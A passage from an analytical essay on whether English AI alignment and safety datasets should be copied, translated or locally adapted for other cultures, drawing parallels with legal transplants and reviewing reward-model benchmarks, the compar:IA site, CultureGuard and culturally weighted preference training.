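If the developer fitted a separate reward model to each country, the score gap would be ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39 in X and ln(0.30/0.70) ≈ −0.85 in Y. Pooling nearly cancels these preferences but leaves a small gap in favor of answer 1. A model that always gives the higher-scoring answer will therefore give everyone answer 1, although 70% of people in Y prefer the other.

With equal numbers of users in the two countries, that model gives 55% of them the answer they prefer. A model that knew the user's country and followed the local majority would satisfy 75%. Collecting more judgments from Y would not solve the problem. Most of the data would favor answer 2 only once Y supplied more than 60% of it, and then the majority in X would get the answer they don't prefer.

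In practice, developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, so it does not always give the higher-scoring answer. In theory, training multiplies the odds of answer 1 by e^(gap/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. A 55% majority among annotators gives a gap of 0.20, so with β = 0.1 the factor is about 7.4. A model that started out giving each answer half the time would end up giving answer 1 about 88% of the time.

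### Two tests of reward models

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 25 reward models judge answers outside English. They used Google Translate to translate about 2,900 items from an English benchmark into 23 languages, and removed items that depend on English, such as requests for rhymes. Each item has a prompt, two answers and a verdict on which is better. They checked whether the models still chose the answer marked as better in the English benchmark.

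All the models did worse than in English, by up to 13 points. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 83.5% across the 23 languages. Among the ten best models, scores fell by an average of 2.3 points on mathematics and programming, but by about 6 on general conversation and on safety. The smaller drop fits coupling, since correct code is correct everywhere. The drop in safety fits less well, because many safety items should depend less on local customs than ordinary conversation does. Poor translation may be part of the reason, as switching from a weaker translation system to Google's raised scores by one to three points.

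Newer models do better. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report in *CROCO* 90.8% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 88.2% for a small reward model whose preference data were entirely in English. They used the small model to rank answers that two other models had written in English and six other European languages, then trained each of those two models on its own better and worse answers. The trained models won 28 of 30 comparisons with the originals, according to two machine judges. English preference data can clearly improve answers in other languages, as we would expect from Watson's theory. But the test questions were about coding, creative writing and mathematics, and the reward model was built on a multilingual language model, so the result provides little evidence about family advice.

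M-RewardBench measures whether a reward model reaches the English verdict in another language, so it cannot show whether speakers of that language share the verdict. But Gureja and colleagues also asked native speakers to judge a sample. Agreement with the English verdicts rose from 84.1% to 94.2% in Hindi, from 86.7% to 95.3% in Indonesian and from 80.0% to 98.0% in Spanish after the researchers filtered and refined the data.

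Some of that rise came from changing the native speakers' labels. The researchers treated most disagreements as annotation errors, typically cases where someone had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. They discussed these with the annotators and corrected the labels to fit what the safety items were supposed to test. This is reasonable for a safety test, but it makes the final figures poor evidence that people in different societies agree. In one Indonesian disagreement, about the effects of deliberately taking many sleeping pills, one answer declined to discuss the question and the other warned that doing so can be fatal. Preferring the warning is not clearly a mistake. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences reversed between English and another language and that their benchmark does not test cultural preferences.

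*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARB, a benchmark that tests reward models' cultural awareness. It has 8,576 prompts for ten cultures, covering everyday customs, values, safety and language, including idioms. For each prompt, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The researchers produced the bad answers by giving language models information about the wrong culture. The top reward model, a large Qwen model, averaged 76.5%. Reward models did consistently well on safety and worst on values, as coupling would predict.

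The researchers also ran several reward models on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of both benchmarks.

| Reward model | M-RewardBench | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 92.3% | 76.0% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 90.4% | 70.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 90.1% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 72.3% |

Guessing gets 50% on M-RewardBench but only 25% on CARB, so the lower CARB scores do not by themselves show that cultural questions are harder. If we rescale both so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, GPT-4o gets 61 on M-RewardBench and 63 on CARB, but INF-ORM falls from 81 to 61. INF-ORM ranks second of the five models on M-RewardBench's translated verdicts and last on CARB's cultural questions, so a developer who looked only at M-RewardBench could choose the wrong reward model.

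Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this by training copies of one language model with 17 different reward models. A reward model's CARB score accounted for more than 60% of the variation in how well the copies did on other tests of cultural knowledge and behaviour, while its M-RewardBench score accounted for less than 10%. The link with CARB may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o helped to write and translate CARB's prompts and graded many of the copies' answers.

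Some reward models also scored answers by superficial signs of culture. The researchers edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish customs, and the weaker reward models' scores changed more when the researchers removed the culture's name, rephrased the answer or translated it than when they replaced a correct cultural detail with a wrong one. The strongest reward models' scores changed more when the detail was wrong. Training with a weak reward model could teach a language model to mention Spain often without teaching it much about Spanish customs.

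CARB has a different weakness from M-RewardBench, which is that it allows only one good answer for each question in each culture. That works for customs nearly everyone knows, but it is doubtful for values. CARB takes its values questions from the World Values Survey, where people in the same country often disagree, so it could mark a reward model wrong for choosing an answer that 45% of a population prefers. It also represents each culture by a language, so Madrid and Bogotá share one set of Spanish questions.

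### France collects its own

A government that finds English data unsuitable can collect preferences from its own public. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that the French government opened in October 2024. Visitors type any request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. By 7 February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of the data was in French, compared with 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large open collection of chatbot conversations.

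These are questions French speakers wanted to ask, so Item B might appear in a form that no American developer would think of, perhaps from the parents' side. But the votes do not show what France prefers, because visitors choose to take part. They also need no account, so nobody knows their age, religion or region. Nearly a third of the prompts concern science, technology or education, possibly because many schools and universities use the site. Meta's survey, by contrast, has a representative sample, but the researchers chose the questions.

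The site also has the problem of missing answers. It had 104 models to draw on by February 2026, but Meta's experiment suggests that answers from many models can still reflect much the same values. Developers cannot freely train on everything the site publishes. The datasets have an open licence, but the answers from proprietary models and some others are available only for analysis and evaluation.

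The service is now expanding to other countries, starting with Denmark. This is closer to transplanting an institution than a rule, because Denmark is importing a procedure for collecting judgments. Danes will supply the judgments, which avoids Legrand's objection to moving a rule's words without their meaning. The procedure could still work differently there, for example if Danish schools take less interest in it and the visitors are older.

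### Does a country have one culture?

Legrand treats each legal culture as one community with its own way of reading. If ordinary people in one country disagree widely about good advice, it is unclear whose reading an imported dataset item should match.

Psychologists have long argued over how much nationality explains people's values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three surveys, the largest covering nearly 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Other researchers defend nations as powerful cultural units. Fischer and Schwartz did find a partial exception in conformity values, which include honouring one's parents. Only these looked like values that a culture might share. Item B may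 therefore be among the harder cases for the view that national differences are small.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten language models' answers to European Social Survey questions with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. It scored how closely each person's answers matched each model's. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in these scores, about as much as, or more than, 15 social factors combined, including education, income and religion. Country and social factors together explained 28% to 43%, leaving more than half unexplained.

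When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country a similar social make-up, the differences between countries hardly shrank, so social make-up explained little of them. For most models, country mattered less on 21 questions about abstract values, such as how much a person resembles someone who values a certain trait, than on the full set. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the full set may partly capture each country's political climate and media. This suggestion is close to Kahn-Freund's view that politics separates industrial countries more than customs do.

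The percentages do not directly measure how much people differ from one another. A socialist and a nationalist who are equally far from a model's answers get the same score, even if they disagree about everything. Wightman and colleagues also asked the models only in English.

Two countries can have opposite majorities even when country explains little of the variation in people's choices. In the pooling example, where X and Y have opposite majorities, country explains only about 25% of the variation. If it explained 7%, the majorities could still be opposite, with 63% preferring answer 1 in one country and 37% in the other. National data can therefore be useful even when people within a country disagree, but a model that followed the local majority in X and Y would still give a quarter of its users the answer they like less.

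Legrand could accept all of this, because he thinks people in one culture share unspoken assumptions, not conclusions. Two people in France might choose opposite answers to Item B even though both assume that the brother may marry without permission. Someone elsewhere might choose the same answer as one of them without sharing that assumption. A survey that records only choices would show that the two French people disagree, but not that they share an assumption.

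That is a fair defence, but Legrand would still have to show that the shared assumptions exist and follow national borders. Researchers could test this using the written explanations in Community Alignment. They could take prompts that people in several countries answered, hide each annotator's country, and ask readers which explanations rest on the same understanding of the question. If people from the same country who chose opposite answers understood the question more similarly than people from different countries who chose the same answer, Legrand would have good evidence for treating a national culture as a unit. If the explanations instead grouped by religion or education, his argument about meaning might still hold, but a dataset's meaning could differ between groups within one country.

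## Whether adapting data works better than copying it

If people in two societies often prefer different answers, adapting a dataset should work better than copying it. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard's findings about imported law suggest the same. Several teams have compared ways of reworking alignment data for other languages, but most used machines to do the reworking, whereas the legal theory is about informed choices by people in the receiving society.

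### Rewriting safety items by machine

In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method to adapt an English safety dataset for speakers of Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. They used the adapted data to train a guard model, which flags harmful user requests and chatbot answers.

1. A language model sorts the English items into cultural and generic ones. A question about how to rob a house is generic. A request for another joke about Jews is cultural, because it may mean little in some countries.

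2. A second model rewrites the cultural items for each target culture, still in English. It changes names, places, food and festivals but keeps the intent. For India, the request might become one for a joke about Sardars, a common word for Sikh men. Four models then vote on whether the new item is harmful, and it survives only if the majority agrees with the original label.

3. Google Translate puts the items into the target language.

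4. The researchers translate each item back into English. An English-language guard model labels the text from before and after the round trip, and the item survives only if the two labels match.

To find out what the rewriting added, the researchers trained another guard model on items they had translated but not adapted. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a model catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms. The table shows averages over eight tests.

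| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| English (an earlier guard model) | 64.2 |
| Translated | 81.7 |
| Adapted, then translated | 82.8 |
| The same, plus machine-written attacks and more filtering | 84.2 |

Translation brought most of the improvement. Adaptation added 1.1 points, and the extra attacks and filtering, which have little to do with culture, added 1.4.

It is doubtful that even the 1.1 points came from a better cultural fit. About four-fifths of the total gain came from XSafety, which consists of translated English requests, and from the requests in PolyGuardPrompts, some of which are also translated from English. On RTP-LX, whose toxic prompts native speakers had adapted, the score fell slightly, from 90.4 to 89.9. The gain on PolyGuardPrompts was also nearly as large in English (3.7 points) as on average (4.0), although adapting items to Thai or Arab culture should help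 little in English. More varied training data would explain these results at least as well.

CultureGuard also reports results for the cultural items in its own test set. Adaptation raised the score on requests from 93.0 to 94.8, but PolyGuard, a rival model whose makers relied mainly on machine translation and had about three times as much data, scored 95.1. CultureGuard was much better at judging answers to such requests, scoring 93.3 to PolyGuard's 85.7, which is the best evidence in its favour. However, the test items came from the same pipeline as CultureGuard's training data, which gave it an advantage.

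### A filter with an English standard

Suppose an English dataset contains a request for a joke about the president, labeled "harmless". Adapted for Thailand, it might become a request for a joke about the king, and insulting the king is a crime there. The pipeline deletes the new request if the four voting models classify it as harmful, and keeps it with its American label if they classify it as harmless. Either way, the Thai dataset contains no record that people in Thailand might judge the request differently.

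Joshi and colleagues have a good reason to use the filters, because a careless rewrite or translation can turn a harmful request into an innocent one. But the filters cannot distinguish this kind of error from a real difference between societies. The pipeline can change the festival in an item but not the verdict, even though the researchers write that perceptions of harm are "deeply rooted in cultural context". They also kept the English dataset's list of harms, which they acknowledge may miss harms specific to one culture. *BabelSafe* avoids the English standard by taking its rules from regional regulations, so regulators decide what counts as harmful.

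Some of the rewriting was superficial too. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, and the rewriting model sometimes returned an item unchanged. The researchers checked only a small sample by hand. Nobody from the receiving societies decided what to keep and what to change, so CultureGuard is weak evidence about adaptation as Berkowitz and colleagues understood it. Colombia's lawmakers, who altered a Spanish code without giving any reason, may be a closer parallel to CultureGuard than Japan's.

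### Making a better copy

Several of the same researchers also tried a more modest improvement on plain translation. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B translate English training data into Hindi but leave unchanged computer code, web addresses, file paths, mathematical symbols, technical abbreviations, tables and any example that translation would spoil. An ordinary translation program may translate part of a computer command into Hindi, which breaks the command.

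They trained a small Hindi model on 200,000 English examples plus 20,000 to 100,000 Hindi ones, and compared selective translation with full translation by Google. Selective translation did better on all four Hindi tests at each of the five Hindi dataset sizes they tried. With 60,000 Hindi examples, for instance, the model solved 42% of a set of school maths problems with selective translation and 38% with full translation.

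With 200,000 unfiltered Hindi examples, the advantage disappeared, and full translation won three of the four tests. The researchers then added preference training with DPO and compared the methods again, with and without filtering. Each method won three of the eight comparisons, and two were ties.

The two Hindi datasets were the same size, so this experiment does separate translation quality from data quantity. However, it didn't test translation quality on safety items. Language models tend to refuse to translate harmful requests, so Paul and colleagues used a guard model to pick out the unsafe examples, about 5% of the total, and sent them all to Google Translate. Item A, the request for help with a bomb, would have read the same in both datasets. Leaving a formula untranslated also belongs at the mechanical end of Kahn-Freund's scale, since it makes the copy more accurate without adapting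 anything to India.

Another option is to translate only the prompts and let the model write its own answers, as Zhang and colleagues did in *CROCO*. The model wrote 64 answers in the target language for each of 20,000 prompts. The preferred answer was the one that their English-trained reward model scored highest. The rejected answer was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, so it was clearly worse but not necessarily the worst.

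They compared this with training the models to imitate translated answers, which lowered their scores on a set of European-language tests in almost every case, by up to 11 points. DPO on the models' own answers never lowered scores by more than 1.3 points and raised them slightly more often than not. The researchers argue convincingly that imitation teaches a model the flaws of a translated answer along with its content, whereas DPO only needs one answer to be better than another.

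They also checked whether translating the prompts helped. For the larger of their two models, translated prompts gave better results than English ones in four of six languages, but the difference was more than half a point only in Italian.

The method makes good use of a model's familiarity with a language and avoids copying foreign answers, but it still imports the standard for ranking answers. For Item B, about the brother whose parents oppose his marriage, a model might write excellent Turkish but still learn to prefer whichever of its answers English-speaking annotators would have liked. The tests could not have detected this, because they did not cover family advice and no people judged the results.

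### When local people supply the judgments

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Deepak and colleagues (2026) used preferences from the societies they wanted to serve. They started with a "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data, and fine-tuned a copy for each of seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The preferences came from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated answers during their own conversations with chatbots.

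For each country, the researchers trained one copy of a reward model on all the local preferences and another only on those that contradicted the global model. They counted how often each copy favoured the answer that other people from the country had preferred.

| Reward model | All test pairs | Pairs the global model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 58.6% | 0% |
| All local preferences | 62.1% | 27.4% |
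| Only contradicting preferences | 46.9% | 63.0% |

The copy trained only on contradicting preferences did worse than chance. It had learned each country's distinctive preferences but lost much of what the country shared with others. The lawmakers whom Berkowitz and colleagues admired avoided this mistake, since an informed decision to keep a foreign rule also counted as adaptation.

To get a better balance, Oh and colleagues gave less weight to preferences that contradicted the global model strongly. If r is the global model's score, a local preference counts for

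e^((r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))/β),

up to a maximum of 1, where β controls how quickly the weight falls. Take β = 1 and suppose that the global model scores the answer about the brother's own choice 1.1 points above the advice to wait. A Mexican annotator who prefers the advice to wait then gets a weight of e^(−1.1), or about a third. If the gap were 3 points, the weight would be about 5%.

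The researchers reason that a strong contradiction is more likely to be an error or an extreme opinion. That may often be true, but a society's firmest differences from the rest of the world would look the same in the data. The researchers stress that they do not assume the global model is right, but their method still makes the weight of a local judgment depend on a model trained elsewhere, much as CultureGuard's filters do.

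Combining the weights with a looser filter raised average accuracy to 63.4%, 1.3 points above training on all the local preferences. A further experiment showed that the choice of data mattered, not just its quantity. When the researchers kept 58% of the preferences, accuracy was 63.7% if they chose them with the global model and 60.3% if they chose them at random.

These gains may depend on starting with a weak model. With the larger Tülu 3 reward model, all the local preferences together raised accuracy only from 62.6% to 62.9%, and filtering and weighting them lowered it to 61.4%.

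The local copies had received more training than the global model, so the rise from 58.6% to 62.1% may not be a benefit of local judgment. To rule out extra training as the explanation, researchers would have to train another copy on the same number of PRISM preferences from other countries. All the data were also in English, including those from Chile and Mexico, and Oh and colleagues warn against assuming the results hold for preferences in people's own languages.

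### The missing trial

None of these experiments isolates the effect of adaptation by local people. CultureGuard comes closest to comparing adapted with translated data, but machines did the adapting, and its filters may have removed different numbers of items from the two datasets. The Hindi experiment held dataset size constant and varied only the translation. The PRISM experiment used local judgments, but on answers that nobody had rewritten for the country.

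A direct test could begin with 3,000 English items, some from a safety dataset and some from a preference dataset, and a receiving society such as Turkey. Researchers would train copies of one model on four Turkish datasets of equal size:

- items that professionals have translated as they stand;
- items that Turkish people have adapted, with freedom to change the labels;
- items that people unfamiliar with Turkey have rewritten just as heavily;
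- native items that Turkish people have written from the same list of topics.

An editor should correct the language in all four, so that none has an advantage merely from better Turkish. The researchers should also repeat each training run several times.

A fair comparison needs datasets that cover the same topics. *CARE* (2025), for example, contains native preference data, including 190 questions about Chinese culture, 196 about Arab culture and 262 about Japanese culture. A model trained on those questions would probably answer other questions about culture better than one trained on a general English dataset, but the subject matter could explain the result as easily as the native authorship.

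Other Turkish people would then write new requests and choose between the models' answers without knowing which model produced each one. The requests should include harmless ones that sound dangerous.

Standard benchmarks are a poor substitute for such judges. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a huge collection of machine-translated text for the first stage of training, researchers checked which documents most resembled the questions in common benchmarks. For most benchmarks, more of the closest matches came from the translated collection than from text originally written in the language. Translated data may therefore look better on these benchmarks than it would to users.

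A machine judge might be good enough for some requests. Yoon and colleagues checked theirs against one native speaker per language, and the judge and the speaker picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time, leaving out ties. But each check covered only about 100 comparisons, and none of the requests asked for family advice.

The trial would also need far more judgments than such checks usually have. If Turkish people really preferred one model's answers 55% of the time, researchers would need about 780 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. *MultiSynt/MT* used 482 human judgments in all, with as few as 20 for a single language. With 20 judgments, the margin of error is about ±22 percentage points.

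If the locally adapted data beat both the translated data and the outsiders' rewrites, that would be good evidence for the prediction from Berkowitz and colleagues. If native data won by a clear margin, that would suggest the English items lacked something that even good adaptation could not supply. If all four did equally well, the result would best support Watson's view that imports mostly work.

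### Who should decide

A successful trial would still not settle who should choose the changes. Graziadei raises the same problem about legal reforms promoted by bodies such as the World Bank, which had spent nearly $3 billion on 330 rule-of-law projects since 1990. Graziadei thinks it is hard to find a reliable standard for judging whether such transfers are legitimate. Three things seem especially important: whether people can find out about the proposed change, whether its promoters disclose how it could affect those concerned, and how much the parties take part in the project.

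CultureGuard does well on the first of these, because it releases both the dataset and the model. It does less well on the second, since a Thai user cannot learn from a table of F1 scores which questions the guard model will block. It fails on the third, because its method needs no human input by design, and the paper presents this as an advantage. People did take part in PRISM, but they did not choose how much weight their preferences would get.

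Some questions may not need a separate answer in every society. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, worry that developers build one region's values into systems used everywhere. They propose human rights as a common core. The committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of 1948 included members from Chile, China, India, Lebanon and the Soviet Union, and movements from indigenous campaigns to the Arab Spring have since claimed these rights.

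Prabhakaran and colleagues answer four objections. Critics complain that rights leave out collective goods and the distribution of wealth, and ignore the value of non-human life. The researchers largely accept both points and reply that respect for rights is necessary but not sufficient. Cultural relativists point out that one society may lawfully practice what another considers a violation. The researchers answer that rights need only be a minimal response to values and threats that many cultures share. In response to the charge of neo-imperialism, they concede that Western governments have used rights for their own ends, but note that anti-colonial movements used them too.

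That last reply is less convincing for datasets, because a developer who cites a right to justify its labels decides for other people what that right requires, whereas people who claim the right against their government decide this for themselves.

A common core would also leave some questions open. It clearly covers Item A. For Item B, Article 16 of the Declaration requires the free and full consent of both spouses, so a model should not help the parents force their son into a marriage. But the article allows a model to advise the son either to insist on his own choice or to wait and persuade his parents, and people in the receiving society would still have to choose between the two.

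The core matters more when local adaptation is itself the danger. In *Malicious Legal Transplants*, Siems discusses transplants that do harm and that at least one of those involved knows to be harmful, unlike imports that merely fit badly. In a typical case, one group uses a law to impose its norms on another without need. Examples include Mussolini's racial laws of 1938, which owed much to Nazi Germany, and section 377 of the Indian Penal Code of 1860, in which Britain made homosexual acts a crime. Before then, Indians may have disapproved of such acts or punished them with a small fine, but they did not treat them as crimes. Other British colonies copied the section, and many kept it after independence.

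Siems thinks outsiders can sometimes prevent such transplants by offering better models or supporting a weaker country against a stronger one. Citizens can oppose them, and lawmakers can bar their successors from changing some rights, as Germany's constitution does with human dignity. None of these safeguards is dependable, because the receiving country's government may want the harmful law.

A dataset could do similar harm. A government might commission local experts to adapt an English safety dataset and have them label ordinary questions about gay relationships as harmful. The experts would know the society well and make informed choices, so the result would count as adaptation in Berkowitz and colleagues' sense. Oh and colleagues see a related danger that their own method could help someone tailor propaganda to a region.

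The proposed trial might not expose the problem. If most people in the country disapproved of homosexuality, a representative group of judges might prefer the model trained on those labels, and the adaptation would look like a success. The researchers would also have to ask gay people there about the model's answers and report their judgments separately, because a representative sample would include too few to change the average.
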